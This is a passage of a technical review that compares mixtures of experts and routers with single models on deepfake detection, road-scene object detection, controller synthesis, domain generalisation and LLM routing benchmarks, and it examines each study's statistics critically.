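The study of faked images by Pereira and colleagues, described earlier, can also be used to compare combinations with single experts. Its 21 frozen detectors come from six designs and four kinds of training data: face swaps, re-enacted faces, wholly synthetic faces and a mixture of these. Their average AUROC over eight image generators ranged from 0.36 to 0.88, so the weakest did worse than chance.

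A combiner can use either the detectors' predictions or their features, the values in the layer before the output. Six detectors of different designs produce 12 prediction values or 9,984 feature values per image. Pereira and colleagues trained each combiner on images from seven generators and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for all eight. The table compares four groups of detectors. The "best single" detector is the one in each group with the highest average on the test generators, and the prediction combiner is whichever did best on each generator, chosen in hindsight.

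| Group of detectors | Best single | Average of probabilities | Best prediction combiner | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six designs, trained on face swaps | 0.787 | 0.682 | 0.817 | 0.898 |
| One design, four kinds of training data | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.921 | 0.846 |
| Four strong detectors | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.910 | 0.850 |
| Six weakest detectors | 0.542 | not reported | 0.721 | 0.619 |

For the six designs, the gain was 0.081 over the best prediction combiner and 0.111 over the best single detector. The plain average was 0.105 worse than that detector because it gave equal weight to several detectors that were barely better than chance. The feature combiner also beat the detector chosen as best in hindsight on seven of the eight generators. On the eighth, DeepFaceLab, the combiner scored 0.916 and the best detector scored 0.960. The feature combiner's lowest score on any generator was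 0.771, compared with 0.591 for the best single detector.

The mean is higher, the worst case is better and the spread is smaller, but the evidence is weak. The generators DeepFaceLab and HeyGen have only 149 and 101 test images. The interval for the gain of 0.081 ran from 0.024 to 0.140, and none of three paired significance tests reached the 0.05 threshold.

In the second group, the feature combiner did worse than both the plain average and the best single detector. That detector's score of 0.884 is probably too high, because its training data included many of the test images. But the next best detector, trained only on synthetic faces, also beat the feature combiner, with 0.854. Much of the gap between the feature combiner and the best prediction combiner came from the two smallest test sets. Without them, the gap shrinks from 0.074 to 0.010.

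Overlap between training and test data can reverse this result. In the benchmark's standard split, 66% of the test images also appear in the data used to fit the combiner, and features beat predictions for the second group by 0.024, winning on all eight generators. Weak baselines also favour features. For the six weakest detectors on the same split, adding tuned decision trees to the baselines reduced the lead of features from 0.232 to 0.060.

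Pereira and colleagues ran every detector on every image and combined the outputs with the same formula each time, without a gate. Their results are evidence about which information a combiner should receive. For the six designs, a linear combiner with about 10,000 parameters did as well as a network with 3.5 million, so access to the features mattered more than the size of the combiner. A gate that receives only final predictions might miss the information in those features.

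### Day and night detectors for road scenes

In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained one object detector on daytime road images and another on night images. They then froze both and trained a gate on images of both kinds to weight the detectors' outputs. The shifted test images showed dawn or dusk, or had their time of day labeled "undefined". The comparison ensemble merged the two detectors' overlapping boxes, using fixed weights based on each detector's overall quality.

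The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The results are for one of the eight versions tested.

| System | Day | Night | Dawn and dusk | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day expert | 60.5 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 76.3 |
| Night expert | 51.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 67.8 |
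| Ensemble | 60.5 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| Gated mixture | 60.8 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 74.4 |
| One detector trained on all the data | 60.8 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |

The versions differ in the size and design of their detectors and in whether the detectors were pretrained on other images. The next table shows how many of the eight gated mixtures outperformed each comparator.

| Test images | Ahead of both experts | Ahead of the ensemble | Ahead of one detector trained on all the data |
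|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 7, with one tie | 8 | 4, with one tie |
| Night | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dawn and dusk | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Undefined | 6 | 0 | 3 |

On dawn and dusk images, the mixture beat the best expert chosen in hindsight every time, but by an average of only 0.7 points. On the undefined images, the ensemble beat the mixture in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points. These scores don't support the conclusion of Pavlitska and colleagues that the mixture consistently matches or slightly exceeds the ensemble on both kinds of shifted image.

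The gate was also inconsistent on the undefined images. Across different gate designs and training methods for the version in the first table, the score on these images ranged from 69.7 to 77.1, while the score on dawn and dusk images varied by less than 0.6. The gate spread its weights widely between the two experts on the undefined images, so it was at least not confidently wrong. There are only 1,876 of these images and they are easier than the others, which makes them an odd test of robustness. Still, the result fits the expectation that a gate is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

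Pavlitska and colleagues also tried training the gate to recognise day and night instead of to reduce detection errors. The overall score was slightly lower, at 58.7 rather than 59.0. They suggest that labels such as "day" are too coarse for predicting which detector will do better on an image.

A single detector trained on all the data usually beat the mixture while using half as many parameters. It won at night in all eight versions. The mixture therefore makes more sense for a developer who already has the two experts and can't pool their training data. But the gate still needs training images from both domains, so any restrictions on sharing data would have to allow that.

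The earlier work by Pavlitska and colleagues on labelling every pixel of a scene supports the same conclusion. When one expert learned from city streets and the other from highways, every gated mixture was more accurate than both the ensemble and a single network trained on both kinds of road. When the experts learned from the same scenes, the mixtures did slightly worse than a single network.

The mixture with specialised experts was also tested on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. On these images, its uncertainty separated correct from incorrect regions better than the ensemble's did, but the ensemble often had lower calibration error.

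### Reinforcement-learning experts in controller synthesis

In controller synthesis, a program looks for a controller, a strategy that keeps a system out of forbidden states and always able to reach its goal. Listing all the states is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of components. The program can instead explore the states step by step, and its speed depends on which step it tries next. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make this choice by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model loses one point for every step, so it learns to find a controller quickly.

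Ubukata and colleagues trained 60 experts to land aeroplanes without collisions, ten for each combination of two or three planes and one to three altitude levels. They tested on all 225 combinations of 1 to 15 planes and 1 to 15 levels. A system solved a setting if it found a controller within 10,000 steps. Single experts did well only in a narrow band of settings around the one they had trained on, and this band differed between experts with different training settings.

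The mixture averages the experts' probabilities for the next step and takes the step with the highest average. The gate sets the weights once, at the start of a search, with a softmax over the scores

score = past strength − entropy + margin.

Past strength estimates, from earlier trials, how few steps an expert needs in settings like the current one. Entropy is the expert's uncertainty about the first step, and the margin is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely steps. An expert therefore gets more weight if it has been fast in similar settings and is confident about its first step.

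Past strength is a flawed estimate because it counts only the settings an expert solved. Suppose one expert solved a single nearby setting in 500 steps and failed on nine others, while another solved all ten in an average of 800 steps. The estimate favours the first expert. The gate's confidence terms may correct this, but they might not if that expert is decisive even when it is wrong.

Ubukata and colleagues report that mixtures solved more settings than any single expert. Adding a second expert helped most, and adding more than three helped little. Larger mixtures took longer per step but needed fewer steps, so six experts took less than six times as long as one.

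The mixture solved more settings in total than the best fixed expert, but this does not show that it matched each specialist in its own band. Ubukata and colleagues also give no result for equal weights, so the gain could come from averaging alone. The gate's estimates came from earlier trials that covered settings outside the experts' training, so although the shift was new to the experts, the gate already had evidence of how they coped with such settings.

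### Mixtures inside one network on DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects. Researchers usually train on all domains but one and test on the one left out, so the test domain is new to the whole system. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared a plain vision transformer with GMoE, a network of similar size that has small experts in two of its layers.

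| Dataset | Plain transformer | GMoE |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS (photograph collections) | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome (office and household objects) | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet (six styles of picture) | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW (satellite images) | 44.8 | 46.6 |

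GMoE was ahead on all eight datasets, by an average of 2.2 points. A 6.5-point gain on the wildlife camera images raised that average. When Li and colleagues trained on paintings alone and tested on five other styles of picture, the average gain was only about 0.5 points.

GMoE mixes experts within the layers of one network, so there is no best expert to compare it with, and these results concern only network design. Its experts process image patches and do not specialise by domain. On bird photographs, one expert handled mainly heads and others mainly background.

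*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), adds a way to separate the effect of the layers from that of the training method. Many methods for handling new domains train a network to represent each class the same way in every source domain. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this discards clues that hold in some domains but not all. Their system, MESSI, has six experts on top of a shared network and aligns each expert's representations only across the domains and classes that the gate often sends to it.

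On PACS, a plain transformer scored 86.2%. Adding the experts with ordinary training raised this by 2.9 points to 89.1%, and the full MESSI training method added another 1.8 points to reach 90.9%. Forcing every expert to align all the domains lowered accuracy to 87.1%, and aligning a random selection lowered it to 87.0%. Over four datasets, MESSI averaged 66.2%, GMoE 64.2% and the plain transformer 61.9%, but MESSI took about six times as long to train as GMoE.

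### Sorting the results

The table sorts the tests that allow a comparison with single experts. A mixture beats every expert if it outperforms the hindsight-best expert on each test set. It wins only on the mean if its average is higher but some expert does better on at least one test set.

| Outcome | Test | Mixture | Best single expert | Average or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats every expert | Object detection, dawn and dusk, eight versions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
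| Wins on the mean only | SADE with adjusted weights, one group of classes at a time | 60.6 | 49.8 | 55.6 |
| Wins on the mean only | Faked images, six designs, features | 0.898 | 0.787 | 0.682 |
| Wins on the mean only | Object detection, undefined time of day, eight versions | 71.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Loses | Faked images, four kinds of training data, features | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.868 |
| Loses | Street scenes, experts trained on the same images | 0.635 | 0.641 (one network) | 0.639 |

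For object detection, the "best single expert" is the better of the two experts in each version, averaged over the versions. The controller-synthesis mixtures and the Fusion of Experts also count as wins on average, since both beat single experts over a range of settings or domains, but there is no evidence that they beat each specialist in its own setting or domain.

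## Tests of routing between language models

A router over whole language models is a hard gate. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe it as a separate layer that analyses each question and picks one model from a pool of independently trained models. Most routers estimate how likely each model is to answer correctly and send the question to the one with the highest estimate. Like any hard gate, a router can gain only by choosing well, and every comparator defined earlier applies to it. Tests of routers are much larger than the vision tests. LLMRouterBench alone contains about 390,000 graded answers.

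### A small gain and a large gap

For LLMRouterBench (January 2026), Li and colleagues collected answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets and tested ten routing methods, including a commercial one. The models form two pools, one of 20 small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and one of 13 flagship models from 2025, such as GPT-5. Li and colleagues trained each router on a random 70% of the questions and tested it on the other 30%, over five splits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the datasets. Shihab and colleagues use the small-model averages as a reference point for their tests.

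| System | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Selector that knows the dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Per-input oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

Among the small models, the best router, Avengers, closes 77% of the gap between the best single model and the selector that knows the dataset, but only 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Avengers needs no neural-network training. It sorts questions into 64 clusters by similarity and uses the models that did well in each cluster. Three more complicated routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%. A fourth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, well below the best single model.

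Avengers wins only on average. Of the 15 datasets, it beat the hindsight-best model on three, tied on one and was behind on eleven. Its largest regret was 7.8 points, on competition mathematics problems with only 18 test questions per split, and its regret on the other datasets was at most 2.4 points. The best single model, Qwen3-8B, fell much further behind on MBPP, a dataset of programming exercises, where it solved 55% and a model specialised in code solved 76%. By a rough calculation, MBPP and one other set of programming exercises account for more than half of the router's average gain, so much of what it learned is probably to send short programming exercises to a coding model.

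The commercial router, OpenRouter, did much worse. On the nine flagship datasets with a score for it, it averaged 49.7%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5, although it could choose from a larger pool that included GPT-5. *VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported results more favourable to routing, using 17 models that answer questions about images. Learned routers generally beat every single model at similar or lower cost, but still fell clearly short of the oracle.

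Shihab and colleagues tested routers inside single benchmarks, where recognising the type of task doesn't help. They used eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks of 200 to 300 questions. The best router beat the best fixed model for each benchmark by 1.4 to 2.6 points, which is 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead over that model. After they corrected for choosing the best of eleven policies from the test results, the interval for its gain started at zero on every benchmark and ended between 12 and 21 points. The data are therefore too few to rule out a large gain.

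### Why routers stay so far below the oracle

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by an average of 0.22 points, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them, was among the leaders on every benchmark.

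Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are strong overall rather than which model will solve a given question. They tested this on hard questions, which only a few models in the pool answer correctly. In a benchmark with a pool of nine models, where a hard question is one that at most three get right, hard questions made up 14% of the questions but about 65% of the gap to the oracle. The routers they examined chose nearly the same mix of models on hard questions as on all questions, mostly the strongest model, although the correct answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the pool.

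Two good routers could choose different models for up to 70% of the questions, but the median difference in their accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

Choosing the strongest model is sensible when nothing in the question indicates which model will succeed. The gap could therefore exist because the questions lack this information or because the routers fail to extract it. To find out, Lu and colleagues increased the training data from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to read the questions and trained that network for routing. Together these changes raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points, leaving the routers about 13 points below the oracle.

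That result suggests that the question contains little more information useful for routing, but the networks that processed the questions were small. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) used much larger ones. Its router feeds the question to an open language model and records the model's internal activations before it generates any text. A small network then uses these activations to predict whether each model in the pool will answer correctly. The activations of an open model with 122 billion parameters gave the best predictions, which were often better than those based on the activations of the answering model itself.

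On part of LLMRouterBench's flagship data, this activation-based router beat the best single model by 10.9 points and closed 46% of the gap to the oracle, compared with 35% for the best router that used ordinary text features. Because the activations depend only on the question, its text must contain more information about which model will succeed than the simpler routers extract.

### Task type and luck

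*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) found that choosing one model for each type of task captured most of the possible gain from routing. Fourteen models answered 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and data extraction. Each model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a question as solved only if both answers were right. The best single model solved 245 questions. At least one other model solved each of 29 of the 49 it missed, so routing could gain at most 29 questions. Choosing one model for each type of task gained 21 of these, and also choosing by language gained two more. That left six for a router that looks at individual questions.

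Lee chose and scored these models on the same questions, so the figure of 21 is probably too high. The questions for each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the models may be good at those datasets rather than at the types of task.

In LLMRouterBench, knowing which dataset a question comes from closes only 22% of the gap to the oracle among small models, compared with 72% in Lee's test. One likely reason is that a large pool of weak models has many chances to be right by luck. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 99.7% of the questions. The best small model scored 59% on GPQA and the oracle scored 97%. LLMRouterBench does not measure how much of the 38-point difference comes from guessing.

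Luck also varies from run to run. Suppose a pool contains three copies of the same model, each with an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. An oracle that sees one answer from each copy succeeds 87.5% of the time, but no router can do better than 50%, because the copies are identical. Lee cites earlier work that separates this luck from a specialist's real advantage by asking the models the same question repeatedly.

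Lee's two runs used identical settings that should have minimised randomness, but 5.37% of the scores still changed. Average accuracy hardly moved, because 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. An oracle, however, can gain from a lucky answer and loses nothing from an unlucky one if another model is right.

Lu and colleagues tested how much of the oracle's lead comes from run-to-run luck by sampling ten answers from each model to each question and counting the model as correct if most were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router, so run-to-run luck is a small part of the gap on that benchmark. The test can't detect luck that repeats across runs, though. A model that always picks the same option without knowing the answer will sometimes be right all ten times, and a router has little chance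 of predicting when.

### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

The results so far come mostly from random splits, where the test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from training. Its router, BARP, picks one model for each training question, receives the quality and cost of only that model's answer, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than average. The two routers it was compared with, RouterDC and GraphRouter, need every model's result on every training question.

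The new tasks were programming exercises (MBPP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| System | Five familiar tasks | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Three new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 70.9 | 68.6 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 64.5 |
| BARP | 73.6 | 68.2 | 83.7 | 46.3 | 66.1 |
| GraphRouter | 65.4 | 64.3 | 70.9 | 22.2 | 52.5 |
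| RouterDC | 63.7 | 39.1 | 69.6 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

BARP was slightly behind the largest model on two of the new tasks and clearly ahead on the third, so its average was higher. The other two routers were already less accurate than the largest model on familiar tasks, and the gap widened on new tasks, from 5 to 12 points for one router and from 7 to 20 points for the other.

BARP's success is less general than it looks from the average. On the familiar tasks, its whole advantage over the largest model came from Natural Questions. HotpotQA, where BARP also won, is a new task, but both sets consist of factual questions, so the resemblance may explain the win. On the other two new tasks, BARP's scores are so close to the largest model's that it probably sent most questions to that model. This is good behaviour on unfamiliar input, but no better than always using the largest model. Wei and colleagues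 also kept the router frozen during the test, so the results do not show whether its ability to learn from partial feedback would help it adapt after deployment.

Varshney and colleagues ran two shift tests on a pool of nine models of very different sizes. In the first, routers trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions routed 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. The table compares each router with a version trained on all the subjects.

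| Router | Learned from all subjects | Learned from science subjects only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation router | 88.9 | 88.2 | −0.7 |
| Unified Multitask | 88.5 | 87.2 | −1.3 |
| Per-Model Multitask | 86.9 | 86.5 | −0.4 |
| GraphRouter | 91.3 | 85.6 | −5.7 |
| Similar-question lookup | 85.8 | 85.4 | −0.4 |
| Matrix Factorization | 86.0 | 81.9 | −4.1 |

GraphRouter was the best router on familiar subjects and the fourth best after the shift. The activation router was the most accurate after the shift. Varshney and colleagues describe its loss of accuracy as the smallest, but two other routers lost less. The versions that learned from all subjects also had more training data, which may explain some of the differences. The comparison doesn't include the best single model, so it shows how steady the routers are but not whether any was worth using.

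In a second, harder test, Varshney and colleagues trained the routers without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, and then tested them on those questions. The activation router was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on such questions. Its predictions of which models would be right had an AUROC of 0.64, while the text-based routers reached at most 0.55, close to chance. The activations therefore remained somewhat informative on unfamiliar questions, despite the large drop in accuracy.

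### What a random split hides

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared the two ways of testing on the recorded responses of 44 models to 393 requests for harmful content in seven categories. The router was meant to send each request to the model least likely to produce a harmful response. On a random split, its rate of harmful responses was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, depending on the size of the pool. When they held out whole categories, the same router's rate was 3.6 to 8.2 points higher than that model's.

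A random split puts requests from every category in both the training and the test data, so a router can learn which model is safest for each category. The router predicted harmful responses with an AUROC of 0.86 on the random split and 0.65 on new categories. The higher figure is a fair estimate if future requests come from the same categories, but it is a poor guide to performance on new kinds of requests.

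The fixed model in this comparison is the one that did best on each group of held-out categories, which is known only in hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore added a more realistic baseline, the fixed model that did best on the training categories. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on held-out categories.

| Models in the pool | Fixed model, best in hindsight | Fixed model, chosen on training data | Router |
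|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

Shift also made choosing a fixed model less reliable. On random splits, the model chosen on training data had a harmful response rate only 0.3 to 3.0 points higher than the best model in hindsight. The router looks bad compared with the best model in hindsight and slightly better than the model chosen on training data, but the median difference between the router and the model chosen on training data was zero.

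This is because the router had mostly stopped routing. For model i and request x, its score is

sᵢ(x) = λ × pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) × p̄ᵢ,

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted risk of a harmful response to this request and p̄ᵢ is the model's average predicted risk. The router picks the model with the lowest score. Suppose model A has a predicted risk of 0.20 on a request and 0.10 on average, while model B has 0.15 and 0.20. With λ = 1 the router picks B. With λ = 0 it picks A, for this request and every other. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the training data, and in their tests with held-out categories it was nearly always zero. The router's average gain over the realistic fixed model came almost entirely from a better way of choosing one model for all requests.

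The size of these effects is uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina counted a response as harmful if either of two judge models classified it as harmful. With all 44 models in the pool, the realistic choice was 11.3 points worse than the hindsight choice by that standard, but only 1.2 points worse according to one judge alone. Three of seven safety datasets met the study's preset criterion for a larger hindsight advantage under shift. On LLMRouterBench's small-model data, choosing the best single model in hindsight gave no advantage with the full pool, even when whole datasets were held out. LLMRouterBench's comparison therefore seems fair to its routers, but its random splits do not show how the routers would perform on a new dataset.

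### Pools with one dominant model

If one model is better than the others on nearly every kind of question, a router has little to gain and can easily do worse than that model. GPT-5 was the best model on seven of LLMRouterBench's ten flagship datasets, so even the selector that knows the dataset gained only 3.2 points over it. Routers had even less to gain in Varshney and colleagues' mixed pool, because all nine models were right or all were wrong on 65% of the questions. The best single model scored 82.2% and the oracle 89.4%. The activation router gained 1.2 points over the best model and one text-based router gained 1.1, but the other four text-based routers were 1.9 to 5.9 points worse than the best model.

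A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the dominant model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an alternative model solves 40% of the questions the dominant model misses but fails on 20% of those it gets right. A perfect router would gain 4 percentage points over the dominant model. A real router gains on average from sending a question to the alternative only if the dominant model has more than a one in three chance of failing on it. The dominant model fails on one question in ten overall, so the router has to find questions where failure is more than three times as likely as usual. Gates in general face the same kind of break-even condition, which is harder to meet on unfamiliar questions because the router's estimates are worse there.

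Bhatti and Vaddina found an extreme case in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents come across malicious instructions while using tools. The safest of 28 configurations acted harmfully in 0.2% of cases and the next safest in 1.1%. Even a perfect router that chose before the agent started work could have reduced harm by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that routing is unnecessary when one model dominates. The benchmark can't show how well routing would work among several models with different weaknesses.

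Lower cost can still justify using a router in such a pool. In LLMRouterBench, the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. If accuracy is the only aim, always using the dominant model is the sound choice, provided that it also leads on categories or datasets not used to select it. A lead on one test set isn't enough to identify such a model. In Lee's test, five different models came first depending on the scoring rule and the language, with small margins between first and second place.
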